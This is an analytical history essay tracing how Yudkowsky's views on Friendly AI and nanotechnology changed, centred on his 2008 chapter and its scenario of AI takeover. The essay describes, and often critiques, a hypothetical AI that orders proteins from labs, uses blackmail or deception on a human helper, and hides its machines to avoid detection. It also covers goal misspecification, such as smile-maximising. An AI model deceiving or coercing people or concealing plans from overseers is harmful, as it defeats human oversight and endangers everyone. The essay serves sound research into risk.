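The email is strong evidence that Yudkowsky's view had changed by the end of 2004, almost four years before he wrote the posts. In it he described AI as a technology easily capable of wiping out the world. When Corwin wrote that he wanted to explain what AI was likely to do, Yudkowsky suggested, "Turn the solar system into paperclips." He also said he missed the days when he could use any promising algorithm. He now thought he could use only those he understood completely, which made Friendly AI harder to build than other AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the work.

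Some of his other memories need correcting. In the 2008 posts he wrote that before 2001 he had assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous. But in March 1999 he had given humanity only even odds of surviving superintelligences. These statements are compatible if "dangerous" means likely to lead to a bad outcome. According to the 1997 argument, a superintelligence would kill everyone only if doing so was right or if nothing was right, so he could think extinction fairly likely without considering it a bad outcome.

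He also seems to have separated intelligence from goals earlier than he remembered. In his 2008 post *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that in 2001 he had not thought he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. Yet in *Creating Friendly AI*, released that June, he had accepted that being cleverer would not stop the Riemann Hypothesis AI from causing a catastrophe. A reader of the post also remembered the change as coming about a year earlier, but dated *Creating Friendly AI* slightly too early, to late 2000 or early 2001.

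So Yudkowsky more likely had the main idea by mid-2001 and took until late 2002 to apply it to his own plans. In 2001 he thought only astonishingly reckless programmers would build the Riemann AI, but in 2002 he realised that he had proposed something just as deadly himself.

There is less evidence for the exact date of the second step. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted Yudkowsky's explanation, written on 9 December 2002, of why the institute worked on AI instead of human intelligence enhancement. He said he would be glad to see other organisations try enhancement, and would offer them his ideas if anyone was willing to spend at least a hundred million dollars a year. But too few people were interested, he wrote, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky was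 still in a hurry, but in this passage the reason was that cheaper computers would make it easier for other people to build AI. The reader couldn't tell whether he wrote the passage before or after the realisation.

By 2004 he had also changed his mind about where a Friendly AI should get its morality. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should then act on the wishes people would share under those conditions.

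He still wanted the AI to answer a question too hard for humans, as he had in 1997. But the answer now depended on facts about human beings, and an AI would have no reason to look for it or act on it unless its programmers had successfully built it to do so. A superintelligence not designed this way might understand human wishes perfectly and ignore them. His ideas were still changing quickly. He wrote that the paper was current as of May 2004 and would last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

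The institute's mission statements are less helpful. *Timeline of AI safety* describes a shift from creating Friendly AI to reducing the risk of unFriendly AI, but dates it only to between 2000 and 2012. The institute's original mission already included the word "Friendly", and the scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) describes the aim in 2000 as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. MIRI's own account, that its founders wanted to accelerate progress, fits what Yudkowsky was writing in 2000 much better. The founders could have adopted a mission to build Friendly AI whether they expected Friendliness to be easy or nearly impossible, so the wording is little evidence of when Yudkowsky's opinion changed.

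### Other explanations

Nanotechnology did not arrive when Yudkowsky expected, but its absence in 2002 and 2006 gave him little reason to stop worrying about it. The estimates he started from in January 2000 imply only about a 5% chance of nanotechnology by the end of 2002 and about 17% by the end of 2006. Even with the somewhat earlier dates he later adopted, he should have expected a world without assemblers in both years.

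Slow progress might still have made the deadline seem less urgent, but this is conjecture, and Yudkowsky did not mention it in his account. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he still treated the danger of nanoweapons as a serious reason for haste, but he no longer thought any reason could excuse building a superintelligence without understanding it.

Official nanotechnology research also moved away from Drexler's proposal. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000, spent most of its money on materials, electronics and other research that had little to do with assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley's public dispute with Drexler ended in 2003, after the date Yudkowsky gives for his change of mind. There is no evidence that the shift in funding or the dispute affected him. If they had persuaded him that molecular nanotechnology was impossible, he probably would not have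 given it to a hostile AI in the chapter he drafted in 2006.

They could have had a more limited effect. Slow progress by human researchers, like Brown's point about the difficulty of design, would weaken the argument for hurrying without making a superintelligence any less dangerous. This would fit what Yudkowsky wrote later, but that doesn't show it happened.

Bostrom's influence is more plausible. His side of their 1998 argument is close to what Yudkowsky later believed, and they went on reading each other's work. Yudkowsky's paperclip remark came a year after Bostrom published the same example, but this does not show who thought of it first.

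But neither Bostrom's objection nor similar ones from Billy Brown and den Otter persuaded Yudkowsky when he first heard them. In the 2004 email he wrote that he would have been wrong about the benevolence of superintelligences even if people on the Extropian list had never bothered him about it. In his account of the change, he credits Atkins, whom he didn't want to cheat, and Gilliam, who asked an awkward question. He may have forgotten or undervalued Bostrom's influence, since people often come round to an objection years later and remember it as their own idea. The documents show that Bostrom held the view first and that Yudkowsky knew it, but not that this is why Yudkowsky adopted it.

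## How did the 2008 chapter turn nanotechnology into AI's weapon?

By 2006 Yudkowsky had believed for more than three years that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but he had argued this mainly with people who already took superintelligence seriously. He could reach a wider audience through *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also has chapters on plagues and physics accidents. His draft chapter is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), and Oxford University Press published the final version in 2008.

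In *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky first argued that people could not count on an AI to mean well, and that it might become extremely capable very quickly. He did not explain how it might get nanotechnology until about two thirds of the way through. The order makes sense, because an AI with terrible weapons is no danger if it would never want to use them.

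### Why not expect an AI to be friendly?

People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky argued that this works because all human brains share nearly the same design. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 has the full set, so evolution cannot produce anything complicated unless almost everyone already has the parts. An AI need not share any of this design, but people tend to imagine that it does, even when they know better. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects heard stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth and still pictured it as something like a person.

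Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to choose designs whose behavior they could predict. No general method can tell what every possible program does, or even whether it multiplies two numbers, but engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, an engineer who wants a bridge to hold thirty tons designs it to do so, rather than arguing that bridges seldom fall. Yudkowsky urged readers not to look for reasons why "a fully generic optimization process would be friendly". He gave the example of the many biologists before the 1960s who found elaborate reasons to expect nice results from natural selection, and were disappointed. He didn't use his own 1997 argument that a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what was right, though it would have been an equally good example.

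A superintelligence won't necessarily do everything it could do. Yudkowsky made fun of people who reason that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Pessimists make the same mistake if they reason that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity because it could. Yudkowsky therefore had to explain how an AI might come to have a goal that would kill people.

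Yudkowsky's explanation was ordinary human error. In 2001 he had thought that only astonishingly reckless programmers would build something like the Riemann Hypothesis AI. In 2008 he pointed to the first communists, who were mostly idealists and had no Soviet example to learn from, and wrote that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, or even unusually stupid". Programmers might build the wrong thing, such as an AI that imposed their favourite political system whether or not it made people happy. They might also write code that did not do what they thought it did.

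Yudkowsky took his example of faulty code from Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that programmers should then make the result the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky compared this to a story about a neural network built to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network did very well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might not be true, but this kind of failure is real. A network trained on smiling people might count a tiny smiley face as a smile.

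Nanotechnology would make this error fatal. While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by doing things that people like, so it seems to work perfectly. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can pursue the same goal by manufacturing smiles, and it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Laboratory tests would not reveal the problem, because the AI could not manufacture smiles there.

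Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. In his design, people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness, and the machine would learn which actions led to happiness. This is an improvement as long as people are the ones expressing agreement. But an AI able to manufacture smiles could probably manufacture expressions of agreement too, so the correction might fail at the same point as the original goal.

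In response to the common expectation that a superintelligent AI would realise its programmers had not meant this, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI does not read its code and hand it back if there is a mistake, because "The code is the AI." Programmers might be able to write an AI that cared about what they had meant, but he considered this a major technical problem in its own right. An AI told to make its programmers as satisfied as possible with its code, for example, might rewrite their brains. The chapter offers no design for an AI that would correct its programmers' mistakes, although in *Creating Friendly AI* he had wanted one and had been fairly confident that he knew how to build it.

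### How fast might an AI improve?

Yudkowsky illustrated rapid self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a football stadium in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. When the team started it up with *k* at 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes.

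An AI that improves itself might behave similarly if each improvement helps it find others. If each one leads to 0.9994 more on average, a single improvement eventually results in a total of about 1,667 improvements, or 1/(1 − 0.9994), and then the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the process can continue indefinitely. After years of slow progress, researchers might move an AI past this threshold with a very small change. Yudkowsky argued that the speed of AI research is therefore little evidence of how fast an AI would progress if it did the research itself.

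The speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. With *k* at 1.0006, the rate of improvement doubles in about 1,155 rounds. That takes about 19 minutes if a round lasts one second, but 22 years if each round requires a week of experiments. Fermi's reactor was controllable only because a few of its neutrons came out about ten seconds late. Without them, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for slow experiments might be controllable for the same reason.

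*k* also might not stay above 1. The easiest improvements would probably come first, and if later ones were much harder to find, the growth would slow or stop. Fermi could use theory to predict what his pile would do, but nobody had a comparable theory of self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a sudden jump. Humans went from caves to skyscrapers very quickly by evolutionary standards, even though their brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and natural selection did not become stronger when humans appeared. A promising AI might also attract enough money to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He considered sharp jumps likely but would not offer a narrow range of predictions. As in 2001, he argued that a design able to cope with a sudden jump should also cope with slow progress, but not the other way round.

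### From protein design to nanotechnology in a week

Yudkowsky next addressed sceptics who accept that an AI might think very fast but point out that it would still have to wait for human hands. He began by estimating how much faster it might think. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and nerve signals travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics would allow a brain to run a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would do a year of human thinking in about 31 seconds.

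A mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience a one-second human action as lasting more than eleven days. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre each second. People in the box would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. The molecular manipulators in Drexler's *Nanosystems* would perform more than a million operations a second, or about one for every second the fast mind experienced, so to that mind they would seem to work at roughly the speed of a human hand.

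Yudkowsky described one way an AI might get molecular nanotechnology. The AI designs proteins with specific roles in a chemical system, orders them by email from commercial laboratories, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology. Some laboratories at the time advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and Yudkowsky imagined the whole process taking about a week.

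The 2008 route expands and corrects his one-sentence version of 2001 by requiring the AI to be able to design proteins for particular jobs. The week begins only once the AI can do this, so it excludes the time the AI needs to learn how. It also allows time for one order, or at most two, so most of the designs would have to work the first time. Whether that is credible depends on how much chemistry an AI could work out without experiments.

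Yudkowsky wrote that a week at a millionfold speedup would give the AI 19,500 years of subjective time. The correct figure is about 19,165:

604,800 seconds × 1,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 19,165 years

He evidently divided by the 31 seconds he had already rounded down, which gives about 19,510. The error is less than 2% and doesn't affect his argument. More importantly, these would be years of thought, almost all spent waiting for results. The 72 hours in the laboratory would feel like more than 8,000 years.

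He described this route as "strictly something I am thinking of", and expected that a mind with thousands of years to think would find something better. He had also warned readers that every added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though it may make the story sound more convincing. If the route had five steps, each with an 80% chance of working, the whole route would have only a 33% chance.

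But an AI that found one route blocked could try another. He compared this to the way a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. If twenty independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 88%. The routes may not be independent, though. If all of them require an AI to design working molecular machines with very few experiments, and there is a 30% chance that this is possible, the chance that at least one route works is at most 30%, however many there are.

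So a fault in the protein route would not refute Yudkowsky, though he has not shown that a better route exists. He kept using the example for many years. In 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he called a very similar story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone, meaning that a real one would do at least this well.

### The same story as good news

Yudkowsky had told a similar story in October 1999, when he posted his "hoped-for timeline" for the Singularity in *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). In it, the Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote, starts running a seed AI on the world's spare computers on 8 January 2008. By nine in the morning the AI is rewriting itself. At ten it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and makes an assembler, and by eleven the assembler has quietly copied itself throughout the Earth's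 atmosphere. Yudkowsky wrote that there would be "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic" when the Singularity arrived everywhere at two in the afternoon.

The AI in this story is even faster than the one in the 2008 chapter, and nobody outside the institute knows what is happening. In 1999 he considered this an advantage because opponents would have no chance to interfere, but in the chapter the same speed means that nobody can stop an AI with bad goals. The chapter's AI also doesn't need a laboratory in the basement because it can use commercial ones, so an AI built by people with no interest in nanotechnology could be just as dangerous.

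### Rapid infrastructure and human atoms

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI was looking for "rapid infrastructure", his term for any means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology would qualify because its basic operations are fast and because its machines could copy themselves, since atoms are identical, ready-made parts available everywhere. He allowed that other kinds might exist. He thought that once an AI had rapid infrastructure, events would happen at the AI's speed instead of human speed, and it could potentially rebuild the solar system with nobody able to resist.

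Nanotechnology becomes a weapon here, but a different kind from those Yudkowsky had feared in 2000. Governments in a nanowar would build machines to kill their enemies, whereas an unFriendly AI would kill people as a side effect of rearranging matter to suit a goal that did not include their survival. The AI would not hate anyone, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". It would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

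Yudkowsky had already mentioned disassembling people for their atoms in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2008 chapter added an account of how this could happen. An ordinary programming mistake gives the AI a bad goal, self-improvement makes it powerful, commercial laboratories give it nanotechnology, and then it uses everything it can reach.

The remark about atoms makes more sense applied to the matter people depend on than to their bodies. All the people alive in 2008 weighed perhaps 300 or 400 million tonnes, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, so an AI would gain almost nothing from using their atoms. They would be in much more danger from an AI that used the air, the oceans and the farmland. The small quantities also suggest the objection that an AI with even slight concern for people could leave them a habitable planet while giving up little. Yudkowsky's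 argument therefore depends on an AI that does not care about them at all, or cares about something that only resembles them, like the smiley faces.

He also exaggerated the speed when he wrote that by the time a person had finished thinking "I should do something", it would be too late. Even by Drexler's fast estimate, a single replicator would need more than eighteen hours to become a ton of machines. The AI could hide the machines until it had enough of them, so humanity might well have lost before anyone noticed. But the reason would be the AI's secret planning rather than its speed, and people who discovered the plan early could have hours or days to respond.

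### The first mover

If one AI can get this far ahead, the future may depend almost entirely on that AI's goals. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. It assumes that the first AI to pass some threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unFriendly. It also assumes that a Friendly AI in that position could protect humanity from hostile AIs, either by preventing anyone from building them or in some other way.

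His 2008 argument still included a guardian AI with the same powers as before, but its main purpose was now to protect people from the next AI rather than to prevent a nanotechnological war between humans, as he had wanted in January 2000.

In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours ahead, a lead that may be enough to disable the rival's research. At a millionfold speedup, six hours would give the leader nearly 700 subjective years to plan. But the leader's physical advantage would depend on how quickly its machines could multiply. If they double every 1,000 seconds and have unlimited supplies, the leader has about three million times as many machines as its rival when the rival builds its first. At 10,000 seconds per doubling, closer to the production systems in *Nanosystems*, it has only four or five times as many.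 It could still win by acting quickly, but the outcome would be much less certain.

Yudkowsky thought the first-mover effect also determined which plans could work. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, society could rely on most AIs being Friendly, as it relies on most people obeying the law, and could punish developers whose AIs caused harm. If a single AI could destroy everything, one bad AI would defeat this plan. A small group might then save the world without persuading anybody else, but it would have to build a Friendly AI on its first attempt, before anyone else carelessly built a dangerous one.

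He planned for this harder case, and thought the work would still be useful if AI turned out to improve slowly. That is probably true of research into Friendliness, but less clearly true of a project to build the first powerful AI, which adds a competitor to the race and may make the others hurry. The institute still had such a plan around 2013. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one of Yudkowsky's old opponents on the subject suggested that somebody defending the plan today might argue that nobody could have known then how hard Friendliness would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. This is a good reason to study the problem but a much weaker reason to switch on the resulting AI, because a failed attempt would kill everyone if Yudkowsky was right about the first-mover effect.

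### What did he still hope for?

Yudkowsky called the chapter "a positive and negative factor" because people who underestimated AI would underestimate both what it could destroy and what it could save. He feared they might overlook "our best hope of survival". A Friendly AI with nanotechnology could probably solve any problem that moving atoms or thinking creatively could solve. He thought even hoping that an AI would cure cancer was unambitious. Cancer, diabetes and obesity are hard to treat because nobody can reprogram living cells, and an AI that could do so could get rid of disease in general.

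He also still preferred AI to come before nanotechnology, for much the same reasons as in 2001, but he was careful to specify Friendly AI. One reason was that he doubted defensive shields could keep up with weapons. People had guns centuries before bulletproof vests, and they used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. These examples show that defences often come late, which is worrying if the first attack could kill everyone. They do not show that defence is impossible, since vaccination eventually eliminated smallpox.

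He also had a reason unrelated to weapons to worry about nanotechnology coming first. He imagined a responsible group of governments that develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents, builds good defences and controls access to the most dangerous machines. Extremely powerful computers would be among the first and apparently safest products, and would become widely available. Somebody would then use them to create an AI by brute force, without really understanding how it works, and everyone would die.

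In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had recommended running a brute-force AI on the first such computers as an emergency plan, but eight years later he described doing so as a way the world could end.

### How did his advice change?

| | January 2000: *The Plan to Singularity* | June 2001: *Creating Friendly AI* | 2008: the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Humans using nanotechnology in war | Military nanotechnology and other dangerous technologies, including unFriendly AI | An AI whose makers wrongly believe that it is Friendly |
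| AI's expected role | A guardian that arrives in time to prevent catastrophe | A Transition Guide that takes control of matter and protects everyone | A guardian if it is Friendly, and otherwise the probable cause of extinction |
| What nanotechnology is for | Weapons in human hands, and computers for a late AI | The Friendly AI's means of rescuing humanity | Any superintelligence's means of remaking the world, whatever its goals |
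| Advice on speed | Finish an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005 | Build a Friendly AI soon after computers are powerful enough | Learn how to make AI Friendly before anyone builds a general AI |

The change in Yudkowsky's advice on speed is clearest in what he counted as failure. In 2000, he thought nanotechnology would probably destroy the world if no AI was built in time. In 2008, he wrote that the only unacceptable result was to succeed at AI and fail at making it Friendly, while failing at both or succeeding at both was acceptable. He could hardly have called a failure to build AI acceptable if he still expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within a few years.

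He still did not advocate stopping. As in 2001, he thought it was much easier to speed up a good technology than to slow down or give up a dangerous one. He also doubted that humanity could avoid building smarter minds forever. A species that faces a constant one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. He thought people with ordinary human judgement could not keep the combined risk of nuclear war, nanotechnological war and hostile AI anywhere near one in a million a year.

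His attitude to regulation had also softened. In 2000 he had wanted supporters to oppose or evade any regulation of AI. In the 2008 chapter he still would not argue for limits on supercomputer use, because he thought such limits would do little good and AI researchers would fight them bitterly. But if a government came close to passing them, he would not make much effort to prevent it, since he did not expect the people building a Friendly AI to need the biggest computers.

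## Could a superintelligence master molecular engineering quickly?

In the 2008 chapter, an AI goes from its first order of proteins to molecular nanotechnology in about a week. That timetable rests on four premises:

- Design is the main thing holding molecular engineering back, so a much better designer would get there much sooner.
- A machine could think far faster than people.
- Scientists already know enough physics for the machine to calculate most of what human engineers would have to find out by experiment.
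- Existing laboratories can make the first parts.

The last premise is the safest, at least for parts made of protein, because laboratories were already selling custom DNA and proteins in 2001. The premise about physics is the most doubtful. It also matters most, because thinking faster does not speed up chemical reactions or deliveries.

### Drexler's automated engineers

Drexler had made much of this argument in *Engines of Creation*. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. He expected technical AI to speed up technology more than social AI would, and thought it might be easier to build because it would not have to imitate a person. Software could already turn a description of what a computer chip should do into a detailed design with little human help. Lenat's program Eurisko had designed fleets that won a war game's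 national championship two years running, although Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. Drexler expected engineers to hand over more and more of the work until they only set goals and chose among the machine's solutions.

He then imagined a computer wired like a brain but built from electronic parts. He compared nerve signals with electronic ones, as Yudkowsky later did, and estimated that the computer would think about a million times as fast as a person. It would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that used fifteen megawatts of electricity and needed three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds, it would do as much design work as an engineer working eight-hour days does in a year.

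Assemblers would have to build this block of sapphire, so it could not help anybody invent them. Drexler's main reason for thinking that automated engineers would seldom need experiments also assumes that assemblers already exist. Engineers test metal parts because they cannot predict how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends. Tiny cracks weaken the metal, and these depend on how the factory processed it. Assemblers would make every part exactly to specification, and when an experiment was unavoidable, they could build the equipment in minutes and run a million trials at once. But engineers would have to make the first assemblers without these advantages.

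People could still do much of the design work early. Drexler expected companies and governments to design products by simulation before anyone had an assembler to make them, which he called "design-ahead". Years of quiet work might then suddenly turn into hardware. He thought this was possible because engineers seldom need exact answers. A bridge designer needs to know that the stress in a cable is less than the stress that would break it, but not the exact value of either. Molecular engineers could likewise leave wide margins for error and prepare alternative designs.

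Drexler's historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew ball bearings about three centuries before anyone could make good ones. Leonardo also drew flying machines that could never have worked, because he understood levers and gears but nobody in his time understood aerodynamics. Drexler thought molecular engineers were better placed, since physicists now knew the laws that govern ordinary matter. But another of his examples suggests caution. In the mid-1950s physicists could see that microscopic circuits were possible, but they could not have foreseen the many small tricks with masks, oxides and implanted ions that factories would use to make them. People who know the physical laws may be able to tell what a technology can eventually do, but not how long it will take to work out how to make it.

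### The story of the alien message

In May 2008 Yudkowsky posted *That Alien Message*, a short story about fast-thinking humans who have no nanotechnology and have to get it from someone else's laboratories. In their world, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, producing a pattern of 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half. After ten years of study, researchers' best theories are that the pattern shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a kind of computer program. A second picture fits the five-dimensional theory, and a third helps them correct their laws of motion for the objects.

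The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very clever, and humanity is probably living in a simulation on their computer. Humans work out the aliens' psychology and persuade them to provide an internet connection. Humans then spend about a century on the aliens' equivalent of the protein folding problem and use the protein route described in the 2008 chapter to get nanotechnology from the aliens' laboratories. By then, three days have passed for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

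This is the chapter's story told from the AI's side, but with a speedup of about 60 billion (half a billion years in three days) instead of a million.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claimed that an ideally rational superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The mathematical basis for this is that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so *n* bits could in principle pick out one possibility among 2ⁿ. A single photograph contains millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics would fit in far fewer.

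That is an upper limit, reached only if every bit adds something new about the question. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that repeated data count only once and unrelated data don't count at all. He thought people who mention the limit usually imagine it must be near human performance, and he saw no reason why it should be.

### How long would it take?

If the AI alternates between thinking and experimenting, the total time is:

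*T* = *H*/*s* + *n* × *t*

Here *H* is how long the thinking would take at human speed, *s* is the speedup, *n* is the number of experiments that must be done one after another, and *t* is how long each one takes. Suppose the project needs a thousand years of human-speed thought, the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person, and each experiment takes three days, the same as the fastest laboratory orders in the chapter.

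| Experiments in sequence | Time thinking | Time experimenting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 hours | 6 days | 6.4 days |
| 10 | 9 hours | 30 days | 30.4 days |
| 100 | 9 hours | 300 days | 300.4 days |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |

If each experiment takes three days, a week allows only two. If the project needs a hundred, an AI that thought infinitely fast would finish only nine hours sooner than this one. Three days is also optimistic, because it covers only making the proteins, and someone also has to mix them and check the results.

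How quickly a superintelligence could master molecular engineering depends on how many experiments have to happen in sequence. If one design in a thousand works, an AI can order a thousand designs at once and lose only three days, although it would spend more money and might attract attention. It can't run steps in parallel when it needs the result of one experiment to plan the next, or when one machine has to build another. Yudkowsky's route has several stages of machines building better machines, so some steps have to happen in order.

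The millionfold speedup is less certain than the table suggests. By Yudkowsky's own 2001 figures, a mind that worked like a brain but a million times as fast would need a hundred of the one-kilogram mechanical computers described in *Nanosystems*, and nobody could build those computers without nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need much less computing power, as he said in late 2008 during a long argument with Robin Hanson on their shared blog, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, but admitted he had no real numbers to support this.

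The speed argument also holds for a slower mind. If a thousand copies of an AI that thought only a hundred times as fast as a person could divide the work evenly, they could do a thousand years of human work in under four days, which is less time than two experiments would take.

Near the end of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that took two years to improve itself would support his main argument as well as one that took a week. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. If the AI had another two years for molecular engineering, it could do more than 240 three-day experiments in sequence. The extra time makes the technical part of the story much more plausible, but it would also give people far more chances to notice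 orders, payments and strange results.

### Is design the main obstacle?

Billy Brown argued in 1998 that molecular machines would be extremely hard to design, and ten years later Yudkowsky largely agreed. He wrote in the debate that when he read *Nanosystems*, he thought Drexler had been properly conservative about everything except debugging. Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have complete control over every bit in a computer, yet still need millions of programmers to make the bits do what they want.

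This supports the premise that design is the main obstacle, but it counts against the one-week timetable. Programmers find many mistakes by running their programs. If a molecular machine has faults that appear only when its parts work together, someone has to build it to find them, and every repair may need another experiment. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people, but it would have to make almost none to finish in two rounds.

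Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would progress gradually in human hands. A machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials, others would probably have machines that could copy themselves from prepared chemicals. Even with a week's lead, the first country would need to design fusion weapons or surveillance bacteria for its machines to build. He thought rivals could probably keep up with one another in nanotechnology if they shared enough results, but he did not think this was true of AI.

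An AI could get far ahead in the way he feared only if design is very hard for people and fairly easy for a superintelligence. Such gaps exist in chess, but a chess program has all the rules and can compute the effect of a move without a physical board.

Hanson doubted that engineers lacked only designs. He wrote that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, and that they employ expensive skilled people because they don't know how to automate the work. In a 1999 essay, he had criticised Drexler for imagining factories that needed almost nothing from the rest of the economy. Such a factory would have to control quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without people, and he thought this would require far more advanced AI than anyone had.

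In Yudkowsky's scenario the advanced AI already exists, so that objection is much weaker. The point about practical skill is harder to answer. An AI can buy some of the skill it lacks by ordering proteins from a company whose staff know how to make them, but it can't buy skill that nobody has yet. Once its designs go beyond what laboratories normally make, somebody has to learn how to handle them, and in Yudkowsky's story the AI's only helper is a person who mixes vials without knowing why.

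### Can calculation replace experiments?

No computer could calculate a large molecule's behavior exactly from the basic laws of quantum mechanics. An exact description of *n* quantum particles that each have two possible states can require 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and an AI would have to as well.

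One common method of simulating molecules treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs and calculates their motion in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 500 billion of these steps. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, reported in 2010 that it had simulated a small protein for a millisecond. The run took months on a supercomputer the laboratory had built for the purpose.

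Fast thinking does not directly speed up such a calculation. The formula needs a third term, the amount of computing divided by the power of the computer. If a simulation takes three months and the experiment takes three days, even a superintelligence should do the experiment. Drexler likewise wrote in 1986 that automated engineers would experiment whenever it was faster or cheaper than calculating.

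A related objection is that protein folding is mathematically intractable. In simplified models, finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. But an engineer needs only enough predictable chains to do the job, as Drexler had argued. Natural proteins are special cases too. Most random chains of amino acids form useless clumps, but natural proteins usually fold quickly because evolution has kept the chains that do. Cells also have other proteins that help them fold and get rid of those that misfold.

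This reply works well for folding and may work for other parts of the problem. An AI could choose stiff, simple parts that approximate methods describe well, and avoid designs that depend on small differences in energy. It would then have fewer designs to choose from and would still have to know where the approximations fail. People usually learn that by comparing calculations with experiments.

### What could it deduce from a falling apple?

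The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to Yudkowsky's story in 2023. He argued that no intelligence, however great, could derive Newton's law of gravity, let alone general relativity, from three frames of a falling apple. Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but two falling apples don't visibly move toward each other, so a webcam video seems to show no attraction between them.

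Calculation supports titotal's point. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move just over a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze would push an apple billions of times as hard. To measure this force between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts.

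To guess Newton's law from the webcam, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous mass lay out of sight beneath the apple, when it would be simpler to suppose that things just fall. General relativity would be even harder to guess, because much of the early evidence for it came from an error of about a hundredth of a degree per century in predictions of Mercury's orbit. titotal also admitted that the pictures of an apple and some grass in his post were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

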